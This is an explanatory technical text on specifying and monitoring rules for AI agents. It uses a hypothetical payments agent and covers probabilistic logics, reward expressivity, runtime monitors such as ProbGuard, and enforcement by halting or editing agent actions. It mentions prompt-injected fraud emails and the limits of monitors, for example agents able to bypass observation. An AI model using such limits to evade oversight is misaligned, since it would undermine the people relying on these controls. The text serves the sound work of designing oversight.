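Rule 6 requires the chance of paying the wrong account to be below 0.1%. It limits how often wrong payments would occur over many runs, so no single trace can satisfy or violate it. An agent with a 0.01% chance meets the rule but may still pay the wrong account on its first day, while an agent with a 1% chance violates the rule but may make its first hundred payments without a mistake.

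The rule also needs a unit, such as a payment or a day. If an agent has an independent 0.05% chance of error on each payment and makes 500 payments a day, its chance of at least one wrong payment that day is 1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or about 22%. Below, the 0.1% limit applies to each payment request.

### A Markov chain for one payment

In a *Markov chain*, each state has a fixed probability of leading to each next state, regardless of how the system reached the current state. The chain below has three states. In *checking*, the agent works out which account to pay. The other two states end the request.

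| From | to *checking* | to *right* | to *wrong* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *checking* | 0.1 | 0.8995 | 0.0005 |
| *right* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *wrong* | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let *x* be the chance that a request in *checking* ends in a wrong payment. Either the agent pays the wrong account now, or it checks again and faces the same chance *x*, so

x = 0.0005 + 0.1x

The solution is x = 0.0005 / 0.9, or about 0.056%, which is within the limit.

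*Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson set out in 1994, can express such limits. It keeps the temporal operators of CTL but replaces "on every run" and "on some run" with a bound on probability. For one request, Rule 6 is

P<0.001(F wrong)

For an agent that handles many requests, it becomes

P=1(G(request → P<0.001(¬closed U wrong)))

which means that whenever a request arrives, the chance of a wrong payment before the request closes is below 0.1%.

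Now suppose the agent checks again 60% of the time and pays the right account 39.95% of the time. The chance of a wrong payment at each step is still 0.05%, but the equation becomes x = 0.0005 + 0.6x, so x is 0.125% and the agent breaks Rule 6. Because the two chains have the same states and possible transitions, every LTL or CTL formula has the same truth value on both, so neither language can express Rule 6.

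Probabilities also change what counts as certain. The CTL formula AF(right ∨ wrong) is false in both chains, because on one run the agent keeps checking forever. The probability of that run is zero, so P=1(F(right ∨ wrong)) is true. A liveness property such as Rule 4 can hold with probability 1 even if some run violates it.

### Checking a chain is cheap, comparing rules is not

To check a PCTL formula on a known finite chain, a program solves one linear equation per state for each "eventually" or "until", as in the calculation above. This takes polynomial time, and model checkers such as PRISM do it routinely.

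Policy analysis is far harder, because it has to consider every possible chain. One difficulty is that some satisfiable formulas have no finite model. Take

P>0(G(¬wrong ∧ P>0(F wrong)))

which requires some chance that the agent never makes a mistake, even though a mistake always remains possible. In a finite chain, the chance of a mistake within some fixed number of steps can't fall below a certain minimum as long as mistakes remain possible, so a mistake eventually happens with probability 1. An infinite chain can satisfy the formula if the agent keeps improving. If its chance of a mistake is 1/4 at the first step, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the total is at most 1/2.

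*The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (Chodil and Kučera, 2024) proves that even the search for a finite model is undecidable, settling a question that had been open for almost 30 years. A program can decide whether a formula has a model with any given number of states, but there is no computable limit on how many states it must try before it can stop looking. The proof stores a whole number in the probabilities of a state's next steps, and uses further formulas to force the following states to store that number plus or minus one. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program.

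If infinite chains also count as models, the problem is *highly undecidable*, so even a machine that knew which programs stop could not solve it. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) covers this case and notes that satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete if formulas can compare probabilities only with 0 and 1. That restriction excludes Rule 6. Giving every rule a deadline is more useful. Chodil and Kučera cite a result that satisfiability is decidable for formulas whose truth depends only on a bounded number of steps. A company can therefore compare limits on what happens within 50 steps, but it has no general method for comparing limits on what happens eventually.

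### When the agent can choose

A Markov chain describes an agent whose behavior is already fixed. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the agent uses a *policy* to choose an action in each state, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A model checker can compute in polynomial time the highest chance of a wrong payment under any policy, so it can check whether Rule 6 holds for all policies. But it is undecidable whether some policy satisfies an arbitrary PCTL formula, even for a finite MDP.

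These methods assume that the agent can see the state. A payments agent may receive an email with new bank details and be unable to tell whether the customer or a fraudster wrote it. In a *partially observable* MDP, the best action can depend on everything the agent has observed so far, and without a time limit there are infinitely many possible histories. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every such model, whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. With a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many histories, so the problem is decidable, but it is still at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

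### Learning the probabilities from runs

Nobody knows the transition probabilities of an agent built on a language model, so engineers have to estimate them. Few studies have done this so far. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce rules for such agents, includes only one study of probabilistic safety in its main collection, on a monitor called ProbGuard. The survey also mentions AgentGuard, which learns an MDP while the agent runs. It suggests, as a next step, using PRISM to check PCTL formulas on learned chains, but ProbGuard already does this.

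*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) starts with atoms chosen by an expert. For the rule that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on, the atoms are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each valuation is one state of a Markov chain. The program counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. In the paper's example, the estimated chance that a robot in the kitchen turns on the stove at the next step is 31/184, or about 17%. The program also adds 1 to the count of every physically possible transition, so that one missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero.

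While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state. If that probability is below a threshold, it either stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The researchers tested both responses on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o mini:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
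| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten. Warnings preserved far more of its usefulness and still cut unsafe runs by about two thirds.

ProbGuard also monitored Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard warned of every violation in seven simulated scenarios, in one case 38.66 seconds ahead. That warning came at a threshold of 0.7, at which it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and the shortest was too late to be useful.

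Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. They calculate that estimating the probability of a violation to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. That estimate would still be too imprecise to check Rule 6, whose limit is a hundredth of the permitted error. The counts that ProbGuard adds also matter when probabilities are this small. If the agent has left a state 184 times without ever paying the wrong account, and three next states are possible, ProbGuard's formula gives a wrong payment a probability of 1/187, or about 0.5%. This is over the limit, while plain counting would give zero. Neither estimate is good evidence of whether the agent meets Rule 6.

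More runs can't correct a poor choice of atoms. A Markov chain assumes that the future depends only on the current state. Suppose one payments agent has just read an email containing a fraudster's instructions and another has read an ordinary email. If no atom records the difference, the chain assigns both the same state and the same predicted risk. The researchers note that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover this kind of error.

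### How many test runs support a 0.1% limit?

A company can also estimate the chance of a wrong payment without a model, by running the agent on many test requests and counting mistakes. If the true chance is *p*, then *n* independent requests all go right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1%, this falls below 5% when

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

so 2,995 requests without a mistake support Rule 6 at 95% confidence. This means that an agent at or above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the test. After one mistake, the company needs about 4,700 requests in total to reach the same confidence, and after two it needs about 6,300. Someone also has to determine, for every test request, which account was the right one.

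Good agents often fail this test. An agent whose true chance of a mistake is 0.05%, half the limit, gets through 2,995 requests without one only about 22% of the time. If a company then adjusts the agent and retests until a version passes, the pass is weaker evidence that the agent meets the limit. If 20 versions all have a true chance of exactly 0.1%, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

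The result applies only to the agent the company tested and to similar requests. A new model, prompt or tool can change the chance of a mistake, so the count has to start again. A change in the requests can have the same effect. Suppose 1% of requests involve foreign accounts, the agent gets 5% of those wrong, and it makes no other mistakes. Its overall chance of error is 0.05%. If foreign accounts grow to 10% of requests, the chance rises to 0.5%, five times the limit. A fraudster who has noticed the weakness can send only foreign-account requests and succeed 5% of the time.

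### Rewards rank policies

A PCTL formula sets a limit, whereas reinforcement learning trains an agent to make a number as large as possible. A *Markov reward function* assigns a number to each transition, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. The value of a policy is the average total reward over its runs. Later rewards count for less because each reward is multiplied by a *discount factor* below 1 once for every step before it.

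*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markov rewards and LTL. It treats an objective as a ranking of policies, whereas the definition used so far treats a rule as a set of allowed behaviors. An LTL formula ranks policies by their probability of satisfying it. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can.

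LTL can produce a ranking of policies that Markov rewards can't. Suppose that at each step an agent either works normally or publishes the customer database, which can't be undone. Each policy has a fixed chance *α* of publishing at each step. The formula G ¬published, which says that the database is never published, has probability 1 if *α* is zero. If *α* is one in a million, the agent eventually publishes with probability 1, so the formula has probability 0, the same as for an agent that publishes immediately. Ranking policies by the probability that they satisfy the formula therefore puts *α* = 0 first and all other policies in a tie.

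No Markov reward function can do this, because small changes in α cause only small changes in value. If all policies with α above zero had the same value, α = 0 would have that value too. For example, with a reward of 1 for each step before publication and a discount factor of 0.99, the value is 100 for α = 0 and about 99.99 for α = 0.000001. Most companies would still prefer the reward-based ranking, since an agent that leaks once in a million steps is better than one that leaks immediately.

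Rewards can also express rankings that LTL can't. Suppose an agent can respond to every complaint with a full answer, a form letter or silence, and nothing else in its environment varies. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 rank the three policies in that order. Each policy produces one trace, and an LTL formula is either true or false of that trace, so a formula can divide the three policies into at most two groups.

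Subramani and colleagues found the same pattern among five other formalisms, each of which can express a ranking that the remaining four can't. Some of the 17 formalisms they compared can express everything that these five can, but the researchers suspect that nobody can efficiently optimize objectives written in those formalisms in general.

### Consistency needs memory

A small version of Rule 7 shows another limit of Markov rewards. Customers from two countries take turns, and the agent grants or denies each request. The company accepts any policy that treats both countries alike, so the agent may grant everything or deny everything, but it may not follow either mixed policy, which grants one country's requests and denies the other's. A Markov reward function scores each decision separately. The two acceptable policies together contain the same four decisions as the two mixed ones, so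 both pairs have the same total value. A Markov reward function therefore can't give both acceptable policies a higher value than both mixed ones.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give a similar example, where an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction but may choose which. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that takes a finite environment and a task, and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. A company must know the environment to use this algorithm. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even if no single reward function works in all of them.

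A *reward machine* solves the consistency problem by adding a finite memory to the reward function. It can store the previous decision and give a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats it. LTL can express the task too, as G((grant → X grant) ∧ (deny → X deny)). Rule 3 also needs memory, because the reward for a transfer should depend on whether an unused approval is on file.

### Rule 6 as an objective

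Discounted rewards, reward machines and LTL all give each trace a score and rank policies by their average score, so they cannot rank policies by whether they comply with Rule 6. Let *r* be the score of a request that ends in a right payment and *w* the score of one that ends in a wrong payment. A policy with error chance *p* has an average score of r − p(r − w). Policies with error chances of 0% and 0.05% both comply, so they should tie, but this requires r = w. A policy that always pays the wrong account would then also tie with them. Subramani and colleagues prove the same for a threshold of 50%, and show that applying a threshold to the average score, instead of to each trace, solves the problem.

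The company probably wants more than compliance. It would like the policy that saves the most money among those that keep Rule 6. Consider three policies:

| Policy | Savings per request | Chance of wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | $0.50 | 0.01% |
| Careful | $0.60 | 0.09% |
| Hasty | $2.00 | 0.11% |

Careful should come first, then slow, then hasty. Subtracting a penalty for each wrong payment can't produce this ranking, because the penalty would have to be more than $1.40 / 0.0002 = $7,000 to put careful above hasty, but less than $0.10 / 0.0008 = $125 to put careful above slow.

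*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this problem is general. If a single Markov reward function can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards can too. An objective that maximizes one reward while keeping another above a threshold is not a weighted sum, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. Specialized algorithms can still train agents on such objectives by handling the two rewards separately.

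How much these results matter depends on whether a reward function has to rank all the policies correctly. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward function makes that policy optimal. But the designer would already have to know the best policy to write such a function. They also argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the other policies affects which one the company gets.

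The requirement that shutdown always remain possible, written in CTL as AG EF off, is hard to express as a reward for a different reason, which is that it depends on what the agent could still do rather than on what it does. In a known environment, an engineer can list all the states from which shutdown is impossible and penalize them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function works in every environment for tasks that really depend on what is possible. An agent that moves from a simulator to a company's real systems would therefore need a new list.

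### Which LTL objectives can an agent learn?

Engineers can also train an agent to satisfy an LTL formula. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to translate the formula into an automaton and combine it with the MDP. Each state of the combined model records both the situation and the agent's progress towards satisfying the formula. An algorithm then assigns rewards so that the policy with the highest value is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

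No such method can come with a full guarantee for every formula. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin call an objective learnable if an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy, with high confidence, after a number of steps that doesn't depend on the unknown transition probabilities. They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true.

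The database example helps explain why. Suppose an agent must choose one of two tools and use it forever. One tool never publishes the database, and the other has a tiny probability of publishing it at each use. However long training lasts, that probability could be so small that the second tool probably won't publish anything during it. The agent then has no evidence about which tool is safe, yet one choice satisfies G ¬published with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. If the formula covers only the first 1,000 steps, the problem disappears, because a probability too small to show up in a long training run hardly matters over 1,000 steps. Discounting has a similar effect, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than 0.005% of its value.

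Existing algorithms guarantee an optimal policy under certain settings, but Shao considers these guarantees impractical because it is unclear how to choose the settings and training takes too many samples. Shao's own algorithm needs fewer samples and also has a proof of optimality, but the impossibility result still applies to it. The payments company can avoid the result by changing Rule 4 to set both a deadline for each complaint and a fixed length for the run, for instance by requiring an answer within 24 hours to every complaint that arrives this month. A deadline alone isn't enough, because the rule would still cover an endless series of complaints.

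## Which rules can be checked or enforced while the agent runs?

Learning an LTL objective with a full guarantee is possible only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. Monitoring requires less, because a monitor judges only the current run. But a run may go on forever, while a monitor has only a finite beginning of it, and later steps can change whether the whole run satisfies the rule. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) treat this limitation as central to the subject.

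### Three verdicts, and then four

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore gave monitors three verdicts instead of two:

- *True* if every continuation of the log satisfies the rule.
- *False* if no continuation does.
- *Not yet known* otherwise.

A good prefix thus gets the verdict true and a bad prefix gets false. The formula ¬transfer U approved can receive all three verdicts. If an approval comes first, the formula is true whatever happens next, and if a transfer comes first, it is false. Until one of them happens, the verdict is inconclusive, and a monitor with only two verdicts would have to report true or false too early.

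Other rules can never get some of the verdicts. Rule 1 has bad prefixes but no good ones, so a log can refute it but never confirm it. A log can confirm "the report is eventually filed", or F filed, once the agent files the report, but no log can refute it, because an agent that hasn't filed the report could still do so later.

A correct monitor for Rule 4 always reports "not yet known". A log can't prove that the rule was broken, since it is a liveness property, or that it was kept, since a customer could still complain tomorrow and never get an answer. This is common. When the three researchers built monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a collection of typical software requirements, 43 of the monitors could only ever report "not yet known".

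In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, they split the third verdict in two. If the outcome is not yet known, the monitor evaluates the formula as though the log ended at the current step and reports *possibly true* or *possibly false*. For Rule 4, the verdict is "possibly false" while a complaint is open and "possibly true" otherwise:

| Step | Event | Rule 1 | F filed | Rule 4 |
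|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a customer complains | possibly true | possibly false | possibly false |
| 2 | the agent files the report | possibly true | true | possibly false |
| 3 | the agent answers the complaint | possibly true | true | possibly true |
| 4 | the agent transfers money under alarm | false | true | possibly true |

The extra verdicts are useful but crude. "Possibly false" can mean that a complaint has been open for three minutes or three months. If each complaint needs its own answer and a busy company always has at least one open, the verdict stays "possibly false" even if the agent answers every complaint within minutes.

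### When is a rule monitorable?

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, following Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, call a rule *monitorable* after a given log if some continuation would still produce a definite verdict. They call it simply monitorable if this holds after every log. Rule 1 and F filed meet this second condition, but Rule 4 doesn't.

Some rules stop being monitorable partway through a run. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) gives an example that, adapted to the payments agent, becomes X check ∨ G F check, which means that the agent checks the alarm at the second step or checks it infinitely often. After one step, a monitor could still confirm the rule by seeing a check at the second step. If the agent doesn't check then, only the "infinitely often" part remains, and no log can confirm or refute it, so the company gains nothing by continuing to monitor the rule.

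The definition also has a weakness, because it counts the combined rule "Rule 1 and Rule 4" as monitorable even though a monitor can't report a complaint that never gets an answer. The combined rule qualifies because the agent can always break it with a transfer under alarm. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a stricter definition. Under it, a rule is monitorable only if some monitor that makes no mistakes detects every violation, or if one detects every run that satisfies the rule. The combined rule fails both tests, because no log can show that a complaint will never be answered or that the alarm rule will hold forever.

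For metric temporal logic, Amara and colleagues prove that counting negations is often enough to show that a rule is monitorable. First write the formula using only F, U, "and" and "not":

- Rule 1: ¬F(alarm ∧ transfer)
- The report: F filed
- Rule 4: ¬F(complaint ∧ ¬F answer)

A monitor can detect every violation of a rule if each F or U without a time limit is inside an odd number of negations. Rule 1 meets this condition because its one F is inside one negation. A monitor can detect every run that satisfies a rule if each such F or U is inside an even number of negations. The report rule meets this condition because its one F is inside zero negations, which counts as even. Rule 4 meets neither condition because its first F is inside one negation and its second is inside two. A formula that meets neither condition may still be monitorable, since it may have a simpler equivalent that meets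 one of them.

These difficulties disappear if the run is known to end, because every formula of finite-trace LTL is true or false of the finished log. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, a 2026 paper on systems of several language-model agents, describes a detector for conflicts such as an agent reading the same value twice and getting different results because another agent changed it in between. Because the detector works on a completed history, it can be proved to find every such conflict and raise no false alarms.

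### What a deadline changes

With a 24-hour deadline, Rule 4 becomes ¬F(complaint ∧ ¬F≤24h answer). The second F now has a time limit, so only the first counts in the test. It is inside one negation, so a monitor can detect every violation. The monitor needs a clock, because a violation occurs when 24 hours pass after a complaint without an answer. Time must also keep advancing, because a trace with infinitely many events inside one hour would never reach the deadline.

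The new rule is stricter than the old one. If a customer complains at 6 p.m. on Friday and the agent answers at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, the agent has kept Rule 4 but missed the deadline. A 30-day deadline would allow for weekends, but the monitor then couldn't report a forgotten complaint until 30 days had passed. The company has to choose the length of the deadline, because the original rule didn't set one.

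### Violations that have become unavoidable

A three-valued monitor reports "false" as soon as no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule, which may be before anything has visibly gone wrong. Suppose one rule, F transfer, requires that the customer eventually get paid, and another, G(frozen → G ¬transfer), forbids a frozen account from ever sending money again. If the account is frozen before the payment, the agent can no longer satisfy both rules. Separate monitors for the two rules would each still report "not yet known", the first because a payment could still come and the second because no money has left the frozen account. A single monitor that checks both rules together would report "false" as soon as the account is frozen.

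Most tools check only whether the log so far breaks a rule. A monitor that also considers all possible continuations is called *anticipatory*. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces*, compare two ways of building one. The usual way is to translate the formula into a finite automaton before the run starts and mark the states from which success is no longer possible. The alternative, *progression*, rewrites the formula after each step into whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy. When the account freezes in the example above, this leaves

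F transfer ∧ G ¬transfer ∧ G(frozen → G ¬transfer)

A satisfiability solver finds that no trace satisfies this formula, so the monitor reports a permanent violation.

Winkler and colleagues tested both methods on 3,637 pairs of a trace and a set of business-process rules, with a limit of 180 seconds per pair. The automaton method finished 2,621 pairs and progression finished 3,535. Running both in parallel and switching to the automaton once it was ready finished 3,577. The automaton method failed mostly because formulas were too large to translate in time. When the translation succeeded, the automaton was usually faster, and a company that checks the same rules on thousands of runs has to build it only once.

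Anticipation matters even more for rules about amounts. Suppose the agent pays a $400 refund in installments. The total paid can never fall, and at some point it must be exactly $400. After payments of $250 and $200, the total is $450, so the rule can no longer be satisfied. A monitor that checks only the log could not report this until the run ends. Anticipatory monitoring with arithmetic is undecidable in general, but Winkler and colleagues prove that progression always reaches a verdict if the rules only compare quantities with each other or with fixed numbers, as they do here. Progression finished 32 of 36 test problems with arithmetic, and the automaton method finished 19. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties* (2026) extends anticipatory monitoring to more kinds of data by combining automata with an SMT solver.

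An anticipatory monitor does not warn of a violation that is only likely. ProbGuard warns of likely violations using estimated probabilities. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) suggests that a language model could propose likely continuations of the agent's run to a formal monitor, which would return to its ordinary verdicts if the proposals were unreliable. The paper is a research proposal and reports no experiments.

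### Enforcing a rule by halting the agent

To enforce Rule 1, a monitor has to intercept a transfer during an alarm before it happens, because detecting it afterward doesn't bring the money back. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors whose only response to a forbidden step is to halt the program that attempts it.

Schneider describes such monitors as *security automata*. The automaton reads each step the agent is about to take. If its current state has a transition for that step, the step goes ahead. Otherwise, the monitor halts the agent. For a version of Rule 3 with a single refund, two states are enough, "no approval yet" and "approved". The first state has no transition for a transfer, so the monitor halts an agent that attempts one before approval.

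Security automata can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to base its decisions on the agent's steps so far. If a step would break the rule, the monitor has to stop the agent even if a later step could repair the damage, because the run might end before the repair. It also has to stop every forbidden run after finitely many steps. Every violation of a rule that can be enforced this way must therefore be final and visible in a finite log, which is what defines a safety property.

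A security automaton can't enforce rule 4. Once a complaint arrives, it can block every action except answering, but it can't make the agent answer. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. The automaton can stop the seller from doing anything other than deliver, but the seller could still take no action.

Even some safety properties can't be enforced. A monitor can detect that 24 hours have passed without an answer, but it can't prevent this by halting the agent, because time keeps passing. If the company instead required an answer within 50 of the agent's own steps, a monitor could enforce the rule by halting the agent before its 51st step, although the customer would still have no answer. In general, a monitor can enforce a safety property without blocking acceptable runs only if it can prevent the step that completes each violation. It can prevent a transfer,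 which is enough to enforce Rule 1 as long as the alarm can't come on between the check and the payment.

Schneider's approach also assumes that the monitor has enough memory, that the agent can't tamper with it, and that it observes every relevant step. The last assumption is hard to meet. To enforce a rule against sending messages after reading a confidential file, engineers have to identify every way the agent could send a message, and an agent that can run its own code may have many.

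### Holding back and inserting actions

A monitor between an agent and its tools can halt the agent, suppress an action or insert an action of its own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied such monitors, which they call *edit automata*, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. They require a monitor to ensure that every resulting run obeys the rule and to leave unchanged any run that already obeys it.

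Suppose every payment needs a debit and a matching credit. When the agent requests the debit, a monitor can hold it back but report to the agent that it succeeded. The monitor then carries out both when the agent requests the credit. If the agent never requests the credit, the debit is never carried out. A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce this rule, because a debit alone breaks it and the monitor would have to stop the agent before every payment.

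The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*, if a program can check the rule on any finite log and the rule allows the agent to do nothing. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite run satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings do. The monitor holds actions back until the log would satisfy the rule with them included, then releases them. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties, such as "a run that does anything must eventually include an audit".

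Rule 4 is a renewal property in its LTL version, where one answer settles all open complaints, but not if each complaint needs its own answer. Events might arrive in this order: complaint 1, complaint 2, answer 1, complaint 3, answer 2, complaint 4, answer 3, and so on. Every customer gets an answer, but at least one complaint is always open, so a monitor that waited for the log to satisfy the rule would wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues make the same argument about programs that must eventually close every resource they open.

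The monitor could also answer complaints itself. Without a deadline, it never has to step in by a particular time, and if it replies too early, it changes a run in which the agent would have answered anyway. With a 24-hour deadline, the monitor can wait until the final minute before sending a standard reply, so it interferes needlessly only when the agent would have answered in that minute. Inserting actions can therefore enforce a deadline that halting the agent can't, if the company accepts a standard reply as an answer.

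Edit automata need more power over the agent's surroundings than security automata do. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't pretend to send an email if the agent then needs the recipient's response, and that it can't insert an action that requires a secret key it lacks. Pretending can also mislead people. If the monitor only pretends to make a debit, the agent may email the customer that the money is on its way, so the monitor would have to hold back that email too.

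### Counting with streams

Rule 5 is a safety property, but a monitor has to add up dollars to enforce it. Stream languages are designed for such calculations. An input stream contains values that arrive over time, such as the amounts of successive transfers, and equations define output streams from it. In Lola, which dates from 2005, an engineer can count unused approvals with an equation like this, written here in simplified notation:

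unused[now] = unused[previous] + approvals[now] − transfers[now]

The monitor keeps a count of approvals minus transfers, starting at zero, and raises an alarm if it becomes negative. This expresses the rule "There have never been more transfers than approvals", which LTL can't express. In theory, the count can outgrow any fixed memory, but an agent won't exhaust a 64-bit number in practice. An average takes one equation for the sum, one for the number of values, and a division.

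Later languages handle time differently. TeSSLa gives every event its own timestamp, so streams don't have to advance together. RTLola adds outputs at fixed rates and calculations over sliding time windows. Copilot, which NASA and the company Galois developed, translates stream equations into C programs that use a constant amount of memory. R2U2, which also began at NASA, mainly evaluates temporal formulas with time limits and can run on a reconfigurable chip.

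An engineer can work out how much memory a Lola monitor needs before deploying it. The compiler draws a graph with one node per stream and labels each reference between streams with its offset in steps. A reference three steps back means storing three old values, and a reference two steps ahead means delaying the result by two steps. Memory has no fixed limit if a loop in the graph leads forward in time. Rule 4 produces such a loop:

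answered[now] = answer[now] or answered[next]

Each value may depend on the next one, which may depend on the one after that, so the monitor may have to keep unresolved values indefinitely.

For Rule 5, an RTLola monitor can compute the total of the past hour once a minute. It needs only 60 subtotals, one per minute, however many transfers the agent makes, whereas MonPoly's tables grow with the number of transfers in the window. But checking once a minute can miss a violation. If the agent sends $3,000 at 9:00:30 and another $3,000 at 10:00:15, the check at 10:00 includes only the first transfer and the check at 10:01 includes only the second. A 61-minute window would include both, but it would also cause some false alarms for transfers slightly more than an hour apart.

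Aircraft engineers were among the first to use these tools. In 2014, Thomas Reinbacher, Kristin Yvonne Rozier and Johann Schumann tested a monitor called R2U2 on flight data from NASA's Swift, an uncrewed electric airplane. One rule required the Swift to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a takeoff command, so a monitor can determine whether each takeoff complied after at most 40 seconds. The researchers designed R2U2 to run on a chip already aboard the airplane. To avoid disturbing the flight software, it read sensor values without sending any commands, which meant it could report violations but not prevent them.

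## Which languages do robotics engineers use?

The Swift's takeoff rule compares a measured altitude with a threshold. LTL can express such a rule only if another program first turns the measurement into an atom, such as *above 600 feet*. Robotics engineers often work this way. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, divide a floor plan into regions such as *kitchen*, *lab* and *wifi*, so that a robot's path through the building becomes a trace of the regions it was in. An LTL formula can then require the robot to keep returning to the kitchen and never leave wifi range.

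Truth values are less suitable for rules about distance, because an engineer adjusting a robot's controls needs to know how close it came to breaking the rule. A robot that passes a person at 2.01 m and one that passes at 6 m both satisfy "more than 2 m away", even though the first nearly broke the rule.

### Signal temporal logic

*Signal temporal logic* (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, applies to *signals*, which are real-valued quantities that change over time. Its formulas have three ingredients:

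- comparisons between a signal and a threshold, such as distance > 2
- the connectives ¬ and ∧, from which ∨ and → follow
- A U[a,b] B, which means that B is true at some moment between *a* and *b* from now and that A is true until then

F[a,b] and G[a,b] again mean "at some moment" and "at every moment", but only within the window. "Stay more than 2 m from people for ten seconds" becomes

G[0,10] (distance > 2)

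Besides a truth value, each formula has a *robustness* score. The rules for computing it, which *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) also uses, replace logical operations with arithmetic:

- The score of distance > 2 is the distance minus 2.
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores and "or" takes the higher.
- G takes the lowest score in the window and F takes the highest.

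Suppose the robot's sensor gives readings of 3.1, 2.4 and 2.6 m during the ten seconds. The scores at those moments are 1.1, 0.4 and 0.6 m. The whole formula gets the lowest score, 0.4 m, which is positive, so the readings satisfy the rule. If the second reading had been 1.7 m, the formula's score would have been −0.3 m, and the negative score would mean that the readings violated the rule.

A score of 0.4 m means that if every reading is wrong by less than 0.4 m, the robot was still more than 2 m away at all three moments. But the score doesn't cover the time between readings. Suppose the readings came at 0, 5 and 10 seconds, and the distance can change by 1 m per second. After the second reading, the robot could have approached for 2.4 seconds, touched the person and backed away to 2.6 m in time for the third. With ten readings a second, the distance could fall at most 5 cm below the readings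 on either side, so a margin of 0.4 m would be ample.

The score is a margin, not a probability. If one robot's sensor is accurate to 5 cm and another's only to 50 cm, both can score 0.4 m, but the second may have broken the rule. The score doesn't show how often either robot will come too close on future runs, so it can't replace the bound in Rule 6. It depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that came as close as 2.4 m only once gets the same score as one that stayed at 2.4 m throughout.

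Combining rules about different quantities causes another difficulty. If a robot stays 0.4 m beyond its minimum distance and 0.2 m/s under its speed limit, the score for both rules together is the smaller margin, 0.2, which comes from the speed rule. In kilometers per hour the speed margin is 0.72, so the combined score is 0.4 and comes from the distance rule. The change of units alone changes which rule looks closer to being broken. An engineer therefore has to decide how many meters count for as much as one meter per second.

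STL can also express part of Rule 5. It can't add up transfers, but a stream monitor can supply the past hour's total as a signal. The rule is then G(total ≤ 5,000), and its score is in dollars. If the highest total was $4,700, the score is $300.

### Planning for a high score

A robot can also plan by searching for the movement with the highest score, which leaves the most room for error. If no movement satisfies the rule, the same search finds the one that violates it least.

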